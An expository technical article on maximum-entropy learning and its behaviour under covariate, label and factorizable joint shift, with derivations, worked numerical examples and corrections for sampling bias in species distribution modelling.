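# Maximum-entropy learning under covariate and label shift

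## Maximum-entropy learning and its prior

Maximum-entropy learning estimates a probability distribution from a few averages measured on training data. The analyst starts from a default distribution and picks the closest distribution to it that reproduces those averages. Logistic regression, a widely used classifier, is a special case. Ecologists use another version to map where a species lives from scattered sightings.

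E. T. Jaynes proposed the method in 1957, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, and described its result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra (1996), in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing*, explain the idea with a translator who always renders the English word "in" as one of five French phrases: *dans*, *en*, *à*, *au cours de* or *pendant*. Someone who knows only this has no reason to favour any of them, so each gets probability 1/5. Suppose a sample then shows that the translator picks *dans* or *à* half the time. The probabilities of those two phrases must now add up to 1/2, but the sample gives no other information, so they get 1/4 each and the other three get 1/6 each.

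That answer used a default (all phrases equally likely) and the measured average. Both usually rest on an unstated assumption that the data used to evaluate the model come from the same distribution as the training data. When the test distribution, p_te, differs from the training distribution, p_tr, the default, the averages or both may need to change.

### From averages to a distribution

The entropy of a distribution p over a finite set of outcomes is H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n outcomes are equally likely.

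The relative entropy D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) compares two distributions, p and q. It is the expected extra log loss from forecasting q when the truth is p, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If q is uniform over n outcomes, D(p‖q) equals ln n − H(p), so the distribution closest to uniform is the one with the highest entropy. The method's name comes from this case and is slightly misleading, because with any other default the method minimises relative entropy and need not maximise entropy.

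A feature is a function f(x) whose average the fitted distribution must match, and this requirement is called a moment constraint. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) includes an application to species, in which the outcomes are the cells of a map and the features are environmental variables, such as annual rainfall, or functions of them. A species may have a hundred recorded sightings or fewer, which is too few to estimate the probability of every cell separately but enough to estimate roughly the average rainfall where the species lives.

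The default distribution, q0, covers whatever the averages leave open. Dudík, Schapire and Phillips (2005), in *Correcting sample selection bias in maximum entropy density estimation*, define it as "the distribution we would choose if we were given no samples". The problem is then:

minimise D(p‖q0) subject to Σ p(x) f_j(x) = f̃_j for every feature j,

where f̃_j is the average of feature j in the training data. To solve it, attach a Lagrange multiplier λ_j to each moment constraint and another, μ, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. This gives the Lagrangian

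Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q0(x)) − Σ_j λ_j (Σ p(x) f_j(x) − f̃_j) − μ (Σ p(x) − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to p(x) to zero yields ln(p(x)/q0(x)) + 1 − λ·f(x) − μ = 0. Solve for p(x), choose μ so that the probabilities sum to one, and the answer is

q_λ(x) = q0(x) exp(λ·f(x)) / Z_λ, with Z_λ = Σ q0(x) exp(λ·f(x)).

This is a Gibbs distribution: the default, tilted by an exponential in the features. Since relative entropy is convex and the constraints are linear, the stationary point is the minimum. (In extreme cases no finite λ will do. If the outcomes are 0, 1 and 2 and the required mean is exactly 2, λ runs off to infinity and the solution is a limit of Gibbs distributions.)

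To find λ, the analyst substitutes the Gibbs form into the Lagrangian and maximises the result, λ·f̃ − ln Z_λ. The average log loss of q_λ on the training data is ln Z_λ − λ·f̃ plus a constant that depends only on q0, so the same λ minimises the log loss. The distribution closest to the default, among those that match the averages, is therefore also the Gibbs distribution under which the training data are most likely. The derivative of the log loss with respect to λ_j is the model's average of feature j minus the measured average, which is zero exactly when the constraint on feature j holds.

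Exact matching is usually a mistake, because an average over a finite sample carries sampling error and the true distribution will almost never satisfy the constraint. The remedy is a margin: require only that the model's average lie within β_j of f̃_j. Each equation then becomes a pair of inequalities, one for the lower edge and one for the upper, each with its own non-negative multiplier. The weight λ_j is the difference between these two multipliers. Only one of the two edges can bind at a time, so the margin's total cost in the dual is β_j|λ_j|, and the problem becomes

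minimise over λ: (average log loss of q_λ) + Σ_j β_j|λ_j|.

Allowing each constraint a margin is equivalent to maximum likelihood with an L1 penalty, as in the lasso. A wider margin on a feature means a heavier penalty on its weight. If the default distribution already satisfies a constraint within its margin, the corresponding weight can stay at zero.

### The same data, a different default

Take three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the mean in the training data is 1. The Gibbs form is q0(x)·tˣ divided by its sum over x, where t = exp(λ). If the default q0 is uniform, t = 1 gives a mean of 1, so the solution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the default is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which has a mean of 0.75, the constraint requires t² = 2. The unnormalised weights are then 0.5, 0.354 and 0.5, and dividing by their sum, 1.354, gives about (0.369, 0.261, 0.369).

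| Default q0 | Required mean | Fitted distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | exactly 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | exactly 1 | (0.369, 0.261, 0.369) |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | within 0.1 of 1 | (0.420, 0.259, 0.320) |
| (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | exactly 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

The first two answers both have a mean of 1, so more data on the mean cannot distinguish them. They differ only because their defaults differ. With a margin of 0.1, the fit moves only as far as it must, to a mean of 0.9, and with a margin of 0.25 or more it would not move at all.

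The default in the last row leans towards 0 even more heavily, yet the answer is again the uniform distribution because (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) is an exponential tilt of the uniform distribution, which the fitted weight undoes. With exact constraints, a default affects the answer only through the part of it that the features cannot express. With margins, the part they can express also matters, because the penalty pulls the fit back towards the default.

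### The worst case

Jaynes justified choosing the closest distribution that fits the constraints as a way of being honest about missing information, but philosophers have disputed this argument for decades. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, gave a different justification by treating forecasting as a game between an observer, who chooses a code for describing outcomes, and nature, which may choose any distribution that satisfies the constraints. The observer's loss is the average length of the code. Since the ideal code length for an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, choosing a code amounts to choosing a forecast, and the average length is the expected log loss.

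In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove in two steps that, for a uniform default and exact moment constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution p* minimizes the observer's worst-case expected log loss. First, the log loss of p* at x is a constant minus λ·f(x), so its expected value depends only on the averages of the features. Those averages are the same for every distribution that nature may choose, so p* has the same expected loss, H(p*), against all of them. Second, if nature chooses p* itself, any other forecast q has an expected loss greater than H(p*), because the relative entropy between two different distributions is positive. The worst-case loss of q is therefore higher than that of p*.

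In the example, the uniform forecast has a log loss of ln 3, about 1.10, whatever the outcome. The forecast (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) also has a mean of 1, and its loss is lower if the outcome is always 1. But if the outcome is 0 or 2 with equal probability, which also gives a mean of 1, that forecast's loss is ln 4, about 1.39.

With a non-uniform default q0, the guarantee applies to the improvement over that default rather than to the absolute loss. Topsøe's "relative" game scores the observer by the improvement over a reference code, and the minimiser of D(p‖q0) maximises the worst-case improvement. The fitted (0.369, 0.261, 0.369) beats its default (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) by 0.044 in expected log loss under every distribution with a mean of 1. But if the outcome is always 1, its log loss is 1.34, which is higher than the uniform forecast's.

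These results hold only if the true distribution satisfies the constraints. In the example, the improvement over the default is 0.347 times the true mean, minus 0.303, which gives the guaranteed 0.044 at a mean of 1. If the training data had a mean of 1 but the test distribution's mean is below about 0.87, the fitted model is worse than the default. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and they point out that minimax reasoning has known problems and that maximum-entropy inference can conflict with Bayesian updating. The mathematical equivalence between maximum entropy and minimax still holds for log loss, and they extend it to other losses by giving each its own entropy.

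### Logistic regression

So far the model has described outcomes x. A classifier needs the probability of a label y given an input x, and features f(x,y) that involve both. Berger and colleagues keep the input frequencies as they are in the training data and maximise the average entropy of p(y|x) over those inputs, subject to the constraints that the model's averages of f(x,y) match the measured ones. The same derivation as before, carried out separately at each x, gives

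p(y|x) = q0(y|x) exp(λ·f(x,y)) / Z_λ(x),

with a uniform q0 in their case. Let the label be 0 or 1 and let the features be y times each coordinate of x. With the uniform default the formula becomes p(1|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ·x)), which is logistic regression, and maximising the entropy again amounts to maximising the likelihood. A non-uniform default adds a known term, ln(q0(1|x)/q0(0|x)), to the log odds.

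The worst-case reading carries over with a restriction that matters a great deal under shift. In the version of Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, nature may choose how labels depend on inputs, within the constraints, but must leave the distribution of the inputs as it is in the training sample. So logistic regression has a guarantee against awkward labels and none against a new mix of inputs. Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification*, note that the derivation, strictly, defines the model only at inputs where training data exist. Using the same formula elsewhere is an extra assumption. (The minimax risk classifiers of Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, do not need to fix the input frequencies.)

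### Three things called a prior

Researchers call q0 a prior, but they also use the word for two other objects, and a paper on distribution shift may well involve all three.

The default distribution is the distribution over outcomes that the analyst chooses as a starting point. Topsøe calls it the reference distribution, which is a less confusing name.

Class proportions, p(y), are the shares of each label in a population. They are a property of the population that one could in principle find by counting. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses "prior distributions" to mean these proportions when it describes a difference between two populations.

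A parameter prior is a probability distribution that the analyst sets over the weights λ before seeing the labels. The L1 penalty above already corresponds to one. As Dudík and colleagues observed in 2007, the penalty is, up to scale and a constant, the negative logarithm of a Laplace density, which peaks sharply at zero, so the penalised fit returns the most probable weights given the data under that prior. "Prior" has the same meaning in PAC-Bayes theory, a family of theorems that bound the error of a model drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the data. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) quotes bounds of this kind that hold for any prior over the set of candidate models.

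Confusing them leads to errors. Suppose 5% of the patients in a training set have flu, and the analyst learns that the share in the clinic is now 20%. If the model has an unpenalized intercept, setting the default to q0(1|x) = 0.2 and refitting does not change the predictions. The intercept's moment constraint makes them average 5% over the training patients whatever constant default the analyst supplies, just as the fit undid the (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) default above. The analyst has to account for the new share somewhere other than the default.

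### Covariate shift and label shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). Covariate shift changes p(x) and holds p(y|x) fixed, while label shift changes p(y) and holds p(x|y) fixed.

Covariate shift means that p(x) changes between training and test while p(y|x) stays the same. It can arise in field surveys because most sampling, as Dudík and colleagues noted in 2005, happens in places that are easy to reach, near towns, roads and waterways. For example, a model might predict from the terrain whether a plant grows at a site. If the roads run through the valleys, valleys might supply 80% of the training sites but make up only 20% of the region that the model has to map. The plant is still as likely to grow at a valley site in the region as at one in the training data, but valley sites are overrepresented in training.

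The density ratio, p_te(x)/p_tr(x), measures the imbalance. It is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for valleys and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for uplands. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that these ratios are also called importance weights. The name comes from the standard correction, which weights each training example by its ratio. The papers use P and Q differently. *A generalized approach to label shift* writes P for the training distribution and Q for the test distribution, and the PAC-Bayes paper does the reverse.

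Label shift means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. It is also called target shift or prior probability shift, where "prior" means the class proportions. The usual example, described in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), is an outbreak in which more people have the disease but its symptoms are the same as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people with flu have a cough, as do 10% of everyone else. If 5% of patients have flu before the outbreak, a patient with a cough has flu with probability 0.04/0.135, or about 30%. If 20% have flu during the outbreak, the probability rises to 0.16/0.24, or about 67%. A classifier that was exactly right before the outbreak would still give 30% for every patient with a cough, less than half the correct probability.

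Under label shift, the correction depends only on the label. The ratio of the joint distributions reduces to p_te(y)/p_tr(y) because p(x|y) cancels (*Learning under Target Shift*, 2026). In the flu example, this ratio is 4 for people with flu and about 0.84 for everyone else.

The two assumptions usually exclude each other, as in the flu example, where p(y|x) changed but p(x|y) did not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) cites a rule of thumb for choosing between them: covariate shift suits problems where the inputs cause the label, and label shift suits problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Both assumptions can hold if the input determines the label with certainty, because p(y|x) then cannot change. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that methods built for label shift are often the better choice in that case,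 because a few class proportions are much easier to work with than a distribution over high-dimensional inputs.

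## What the i.i.d. assumption supplies, and how to tell which part has failed

Most guarantees for maximum-entropy learning assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). These are two separate assumptions, and they fail for different reasons. Examples are independent if, given the distribution that produced them, one example carries no information about the others. They are identically distributed if the same distribution produced them all. Analysts usually extend this second assumption to the test examples, so that p_te = p_tr.

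### What each half gives the learner

Independence lets errors partly cancel, so the average of m independent values has a standard error proportional to 1/√m, and the margins on the moment constraints can shrink as the sample grows. Suppose a museum holds 10,000 records of a species from 100 expeditions, with 100 records from each. If every record from an expedition has the same rainfall, the museum effectively has 100 observations, and the margin on average rainfall should be ten times wider than for 10,000 independent records. Weaker dependence also widens the margin. With a correlation of only 0.1 between records from the same expedition, the variance of the average rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and the 10,000 records are about as precise as 917 independent ones.

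Dependence of this kind does not bias the average, so widening the margins is enough to account for it. An analyst can detect it by computing the average for each expedition separately. If those averages vary much more than averages of 100 independent records would, the margins are too narrow.

The assumption of identical distributions supplies more. It makes a training average an estimate of the test average, which is the whole justification for the constraint. It also lets input frequencies carry over from training to test. Logistic regression averages its log loss over the training inputs, which is the right average only if the test inputs come in the same mix. Class proportions carry over too, so an unpenalised intercept can safely make the average prediction match each label's training share.

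Cross-validation depends on both halves of the i.i.d. assumption. The analyst holds back part of the training data, fits the model to the rest and measures the loss on the part held back. This estimates the loss under p_tr, which can stand in for the loss under p_te only if the two distributions are the same. Importance-weighted versions try to correct for a difference. If records from one expedition fall on both sides of the split, dependence between them makes the estimated loss too low even without a shift.

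### The guarantee for unbiased data

Let π be the true distribution, q̂ the fitted one and [a_j, b_j] the interval within which the fit must keep the average of feature j. Dudík and colleagues state in their 2005 paper that if π itself satisfies every constraint, then for any Gibbs distribution q* with weights λ*,

D(π‖q̂) ≤ D(π‖q*) + Σ_j (b_j − a_j)|λ*_j|.

The fit is therefore almost as close to the truth as the best Gibbs distribution. The difference is at most the width of each feature's interval times the weight the best distribution puts on that feature, summed over all features.

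The proof is short, and it makes clear where the assumption enters. Write c_j for the midpoint of interval j and w_j for half its width. The fit minimises

L(λ) = ln Z_λ − λ·c + Σ_j w_j|λ_j|.

The analyst would rather minimise D(π‖q_λ), which equals T(λ) = ln Z_λ − λ·π[f] plus a constant, where π[f] stands for the true averages of the features. If each true average lies within w_j of c_j, then L(λ) is at least T(λ) and exceeds it by at most 2Σ_j w_j|λ_j|. Hence

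T(λ̂) ≤ L(λ̂) ≤ L(λ*) ≤ T(λ*) + 2Σ_j w_j|λ*_j|,

and 2w_j is b_j − a_j.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a rate. For m independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses its expectation by more than β is at most 2exp(−2mβ²). With n features, the probability that any of the n averages misses by that much is at most n times as large. Setting this total to δ and solving for β gives

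β = √(ln(2n/δ)/(2m)).

If every interval extends β to either side of the training average, all the true averages lie inside with probability at least 1 − δ. The excess is then at most 2β‖λ*‖₁, where ‖λ*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This bound is of order ‖λ*‖₁√(log n/m).

With 100 features, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, β is √(8.29/20,000), or about 0.02. Four times as many examples would halve it. A hundred times as many features would widen it by only a quarter, so the method can afford a long list of candidate features. If the weights of the best Gibbs distribution add up to 5 in absolute value, the fit loses at most about 0.2 in expected log loss against it. (In practice, Dudík and colleagues scale each margin by the feature's sample standard deviation and tune a common multiplier.)

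Under shift, the analyst cares about p_te, and the theorem applies to p_te only if p_te satisfies the constraints. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.5 in training and 0.6 at test. If the margin is 0.02, the test mean is five margins from the training mean. With a million training examples, the margin falls to 0.002 and the test mean is fifty margins away. More training data make the estimate of the training mean more precise but don't bring it closer to the test mean.

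The same proof shows that if the test mean of feature j lies a distance s_j outside its interval, the bound gains the term Σ_j s_j(|λ̂_j| + |λ*_j|), which doesn't vanish as m grows. For one feature whose mean shifts by 0.1 and whose weight is 1 in both distributions, this term approaches 0.2. An analyst can restore the guarantee by widening the interval until it contains the test mean, but needs some idea of how far the mean has moved.

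This problem may not affect a classifier under covariate shift. The averages of its features change with the input distribution, but if the logistic formula describes p(y|x) correctly, the same weights are correct for any input distribution.

### When the default stops mattering

Richer features reduce the influence of the default distribution. In the earlier example, with outcomes 0, 1 and 2 and a mean of 1, the answer depended on the default. Suppose we add a feature that equals 1 when the outcome is 1 and 0 otherwise, and its average is 0.3. Only the probabilities (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) match both averages and sum to one, so the answer is now the same for all of those defaults.

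In general, the default's influence fades if the margins shrink towards zero while the features become rich enough to describe any difference between the default and the truth. Rich features alone are not enough. Suppose a map has 10,000 cells and a separate feature for each. Some Gibbs distribution then matches the truth exactly, so D(π‖q*) is zero. But if the logarithm of π/q0 is typically about 0.5 in size, the absolute values of the weights add up to about 5,000, and with 10,000 records the bound on the excess is around 250, which is too large to be useful. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare cells, but even with a tighter bound the problem would remain. With about one record per cell, the margins leave many weights at zero, and those cells keep their relative probabilities from the default.

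In some cases the default's influence never fades. If the features are fixed and cannot describe how the true distribution differs from the default, the fit converges to the distribution closest to the default among those with the right feature averages, which may not be the true one. If the default gives an outcome zero probability, no exponential tilt can raise it. If a classifier has a separate, lightly penalised feature for each combination of input value and label, its prediction at an input that never occurs in training stays at the default q0(y|x), however many examples of other inputs are added. This last case becomes common under covariate shift.

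Removing the default's influence does not protect the model against a shift either. As the features describe the training distribution more accurately, the fitted model reproduces it more closely, including any properties the test population does not share.

### One set of inputs, two explanations

Analysts often have labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. By comparing the input frequencies, they can see that something has changed, but they may not be able to tell what.

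Suppose that x and y each take the values 0 and 1. In training, p(y=1) = 0.5, p(x=1|y=1) = 0.8 and p(x=1|y=0) = 0.2. Half the training inputs therefore have x = 1, and p(y=1|x) is 0.8 when x = 1 and 0.2 when x = 0. At test, 62% of 1,000 inputs have x = 1. This is more than seven standard errors above the training proportion, so chance is very unlikely to explain the increase.

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same, and the new share of positives is 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.572. Under label shift, p(x|y) stays the same, and the new share r must satisfy 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.62, which gives r = 0.70. The table shows what each explanation implies for 1,000 test examples.

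| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1 and y = 1 | 496 | 560 |
| x = 1 and y = 0 | 124 | 60 |
| x = 0 and y = 1 | 76 | 140 |
| x = 0 and y = 0 | 304 | 240 |
| Share with y = 1 | 0.572 | 0.70 |
| Probability of y = 1 when x = 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Probability of y = 1 when x = 0 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Both columns contain 620 examples with x = 1, so no number of unlabelled inputs could distinguish the two explanations. But a doctor who treats every patient with at least a 30% chance of disease would treat the patients with x = 0 under one explanation and not under the other. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, explains more generally that joint distributions with the same observed input frequencies cannot be distinguished without labels, so the analyst has to assume that something stayed constant.

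Maximum entropy always selects covariate shift if we take the training distribution as the default and choose the closest joint distribution with the new input frequencies. This is because the relative entropy between joint distributions is the sum of a term for the inputs and a term for the labels given the inputs, and leaving p(y|x) unchanged makes the second term zero. In the example, covariate shift has a relative entropy of 0.029 from the training distribution, and label shift has 0.082. This ranking comes from the choice of distance and is not evidence about whether p(y|x) changed.

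Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift when x has more than two values. Suppose x is low, medium or high, with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) when y = 1 and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when y = 0. Under label shift, 30% of inputs must be medium whatever the class proportions. If 45% of a large test sample is medium, then p(x|y) has changed. Such a test can't rule out covariate shift, which is consistent with any test inputs as long as each kind of input also occurs in training. A good fit to the test inputs is therefore not evidence for covariate shift.

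### Causes and collection

The causal direction between x and y is the usual guide. Amos Storkey explains why in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A change in circumstances often alters a cause without altering how that cause produces its effect. Storkey's example of covariate shift is a model that predicts from people's recent smoking habits whether they will have lung cancer in five years. Future cancer can't cause present smoking. If a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, the risk for a person with given habits should stay the same, so p(y|x) carries over.

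In a spam filter, causation runs the other way, from y to x, because whether a message is spam affects which words it contains. If the share of spam rises, spam and ordinary mail may each keep their usual vocabulary, in which case p(x|y) stays the same but p(y|x) changes. In the worked example, an analyst who thinks x causes y would therefore report 57% positives, and one who thinks y causes x would report 70%. Logistic regression can fit the training data equally well in both cases, and a good cross-validation score is not evidence that its predictions will remain accurate after the shift.

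Storkey deliberately sets confounders aside in the smoking example, but a ban also makes some smokers quit, and they keep part of their old risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who never smoked have a 1% risk and people who quit have a 5% risk. If 10% of current non-smokers are quitters, the group's overall risk is 1.4%. If the ban raises that share to 30%, the risk rises to 2.2%. Covariate shift might therefore hold when the covariate is a person's full smoking history but fail when it is only their recent habits.

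Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves a general version of this. If an analyst drops or coarsens inputs, covariate shift is guaranteed to still hold, for every test distribution that training covers, only if the reduced inputs determine the same p(y|x) as the full ones. Label shift still holds after any reduction, because if the distribution of x within each class is unchanged, so is the distribution of anything computed from x. The features in maximum-entropy learning are often such a reduction, so leaving out a variable that both predicts the label and shifts can break the assumption that a covariate-shift correction depends on.

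Data collection can determine the type of shift, regardless of whether x causes y or y causes x. If the test examples represent the whole population and the training examples are a selected part of it, then p_tr(x,y) is proportional to p_te(x,y) times the probability of selecting an example with that x and y. Selection that depends only on x produces covariate shift, and selection that depends only on y produces label shift.

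In lending, a borrower's income and debts affect whether the borrower defaults, which points to covariate shift. But defaults are rare, and analysts often balance the training set by discarding most repaid loans. If 2% of loans default, keeping every default and one in 49 repaid loans gives equal numbers of each. By balancing the data, the analyst creates label shift with an exactly known ratio, and a predicted default probability of 50% in the balanced data corresponds to 2% in the real portfolio. Storkey observes that practitioners sometimes skip this correction because the uncorrected classifier seems to work better. With a 50% cut-off, skipping it amounts to treating a missed default as 49 times as costly as a false alarm, which may be sensible but should be deliberate.

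Selection can also be unintentional. Storkey mentions drivers' speeds measured at a fixed point on a motorway, where fast cars pass more often than slow ones. If speed is the label, selection depends on the label. Another case is a set of handwritten characters from which someone has removed the illegible ones. This selection depends on the image, but it also changes the class proportions because some characters are more likely than others to be written badly.

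Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* that if a disease occurs at a new hospital but never in the training data, an analyst without other knowledge cannot estimate how often it occurs or what it looks like, even with causal reasoning.

### A few labelled test examples

Labels from the test population are better evidence than an argument about causes. Storkey argues that deploying a model without checking it in the environment where it will run is usually negligent, and that even a few labels from that environment are very informative.

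The analyst can also choose which examples to label. In the worked case, the two explanations' predictions differ most at x = 0, where 20% of inputs are positive under covariate shift and 37% under label shift. Suppose the analyst labels 100 randomly chosen test examples with x = 0, then chooses label shift if more than 28 are positive and covariate shift otherwise. This rule is wrong less than one time in twenty, whichever explanation is true. Labeling 100 examples at x = 1 would help less, because the predictions there are 80% and 90%. If only five of the 100 examples with x = 0 were positive, the analyst should reject both explanations.

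### When both kinds of shift occur

Inputs and labels may both have shifted. In 2021 He, Yang and Wang proposed a broader assumption, factorizable joint shift, under which

p_te(x,y)/p_tr(x,y) = u(x)v(y)

for some functions u and v. Covariate shift is the case where v is constant, and label shift is the case where u is constant. The assumption holds, for instance, if one filter selects training examples by their inputs and another, acting independently, selects them by their labels. He and colleagues also offered a method for estimating the ratio from unlabelled test inputs, which seemed to spare the analyst the choice between the two simpler assumptions.

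It does not. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, proves that with two classes, and inputs that never settle the label with certainty, every class proportion strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any given test inputs. In the worked case, the assumption fixes only the odds ratio, which is the odds of y = 1 when x = 1 divided by the odds when x = 0. In training it is 4/0.25 = 16, and multiplying by u(x)v(y) leaves it at 16. All of the following fit a test population in which 62% of inputs have x = 1:

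| Assumed share with y = 1 | Probability of y = 1 when x = 0 | Probability of y = 1 when x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 0.572 (covariate shift) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 (label shift) | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

He et al. noticed that their method tended to return plain covariate shift. Tasche traces this to the method's objective, which fills in the missing test labels using the training p(y|x) and so appears to assume covariate shift from the start.

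The broader assumption becomes useful when the class proportions are known from another source, such as a central bank's figures on loan defaults. With two classes, the solution is then unique as long as x carries some information about y. Maximum entropy gives the same solution if the training distribution is the reference distribution and the constraints fix both the input frequencies and the class proportions. The Gibbs distribution has one weight for each value of x and one for each value of y, so its exponential factor is u(x)v(y).

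*Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends the analysis to numerical labels and proves that every factorizable shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Dong and colleagues had observed this decomposition earlier. For analysts who have only unlabelled test inputs, the paper proposes requiring v(y) to equal the actual ratio p_te(y)/p_tr(y). An iterative algorithm then looks for a label shift that brings the predicted inputs close to the observed ones, and a covariate shift can account for the remaining mismatch, if a solution of this form exists. The covariate shift doesn't change p(y|x), so someone who only wants predictions can ignore that mismatch.

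Even this constraint does not always determine a single label distribution. In one of Tasche's examples, the label is a number with a normal distribution in training, and the input takes only two values, one of which rises from about 16% of cases in training to 40% at test. Tasche ran the algorithm under label shift from three starting points. Each run reproduced the 40% almost exactly, but a single input frequency cannot determine a whole curve, and the three label distributions clearly differed from one another and from the one that covariate shift implies. Label shift gave a single answer in the worked case because the label had only two values and x distinguished between them.

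Factorizable shift also does not cover every change. With two classes, if the input frequencies and class proportions both stay the same, a factorizable shift must leave the joint distribution unchanged. The assumption therefore excludes a test population that still has 50% of x = 1 and 50% of y = 1 but a weaker link between x and y. In the worked case, labelled test examples from both values of x would reveal such a change, because the odds ratio would no longer be 16.

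In the 2023 paper, Tasche prefers a different compromise, sparse joint shift, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou proposed in 2022. In its simplest form, label shift holds within each stratum of the population, such as an age group, but the mix of strata may also change. For example, a test for an infection might detect a larger share of cases among the young than among the old. If the people in the test data are older than those in the training data, the overall detection rate changes, but the rate within each age group may not. The analyst can then estimate the share of infected people in each group, usually uniquely, and weight the results by the group sizes in the test data.

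The same calculation also tests the ordinary label shift assumption. If p(x|y) has not changed in the population, it has not changed within any age group, so the stratified and unstratified estimates must agree up to sampling error. A gap larger than sampling error means the assumption is false, but agreement does not prove it true.

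## Choosing the default distribution when samples are biased

Collectors tend to work near roads and towns, so an analyst who maps a species from museum records often knows roughly how those records misrepresent the region. The analyst can use that knowledge to correct either the averages or the default distribution. The two corrections have different guarantees and performed very differently on real data.

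Let π be the true distribution of the species over the cells of a map, and let s be the sampling distribution, which gives the relative chance that a collector visits each cell. If collectors choose where to go without regard to whether the species is there, the records follow the normalised product

πs(x) = π(x)s(x) / C, with C = Σ π(x)s(x).

The training distribution p_tr is then πs, the test distribution p_te is π, and the density ratio p_te(x)/p_tr(x) is proportional to 1/s(x).

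Without a correction, maximum entropy estimates πs. In *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) describe a region where roads follow ridges and towns stand on fertile soil. A model fitted to roadside records there would associate a species with ridges and fertile soil, even if it lives everywhere. They also simulated a species in Ontario. When the south was sampled 50 times as heavily as the north, a model trained on presences and absences still produced a map much like the true one, but a model trained on presences and random sites produced a map only weakly related to it. Heavy sampling of the south adds both presences and absences there, so the proportion of presences at each kind of site stays about right. Without absences, a cluster of records could result from either an abundant species or heavy sampling.

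In 2005, Dudík and colleagues proposed three corrections for this presence-only case. All three need some information about s during training, but none uses s for prediction, because ecologists often apply a fitted model to another region or a future climate.

### Correcting the averages or the default

To debias the averages, the analyst keeps the default q0 and changes the constraints. Under πs, the average of f/s is π[f]/C, because the factors of s cancel, and the average of 1/s is 1/C. Their ratio is π[f], the true average. The analyst computes the averages of f_j/s and 1/s over the records and puts a margin around each. Dividing the lower end of the interval for f_j/s by the upper end of the interval for 1/s gives a lower limit for π[f_j], and the opposite ends give an upper limit. After discarding any values that f_j cannot take, the analyst fits the model as usual.

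If the intervals contain the true averages, the guarantee for unbiased data applies to π itself. As records accumulate, the fit becomes as good as the best Gibbs distribution.

However, dividing by s makes the averages noisy. In the earlier example, valleys cover 20% of the region but supply 80% of the records, so the weights are again 0.25 for valleys and 4 for uplands. If a species is equally common everywhere, 20 of its 100 records come from the uplands, and those 20 carry 80% of the weight. For a feature unrelated to terrain, the 100 weighted records estimate the average about as precisely as 31 equally weighted ones.

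The intervals are also wider than necessary. In this example, the true share of the species in the uplands is 0.8, and the ratio estimates it with a standard error of about 0.04. With margins of one standard error, the interval for the numerator runs from 0.64 to 0.96 and the interval for the denominator from 0.85 to 1.15, so the combined limits are 0.56 and 1. Too many upland records raise both the numerator and the denominator, so their errors largely cancel in the ratio, but the procedure allows for errors in opposite directions.

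To factor the bias out, the analyst changes the default and keeps the averages unchanged. The analyst multiplies q0 by s, normalises the product, and uses it as the default when fitting a maximum-entropy model to the records. The fitted distribution has the form q0(x)s(x) exp(λ·f(x))/Z. Dividing it by s(x) and normalising again gives the estimate of π, which is proportional to q0(x) exp(λ·f(x)).

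If q0 is the default distribution for the truth, then q0·s must be the default for the biased data, because someone who has no records and believes that the species follows q0 should expect its records to follow q0·s. An analyst might instead use a uniform default for the biased data and still divide by s at the end. If there are so few records that the margins are wide enough for the fit to stay at the default, the resulting map is proportional to 1/s, so it places the species where collectors seldom go. With the correct default, the map would be q0.

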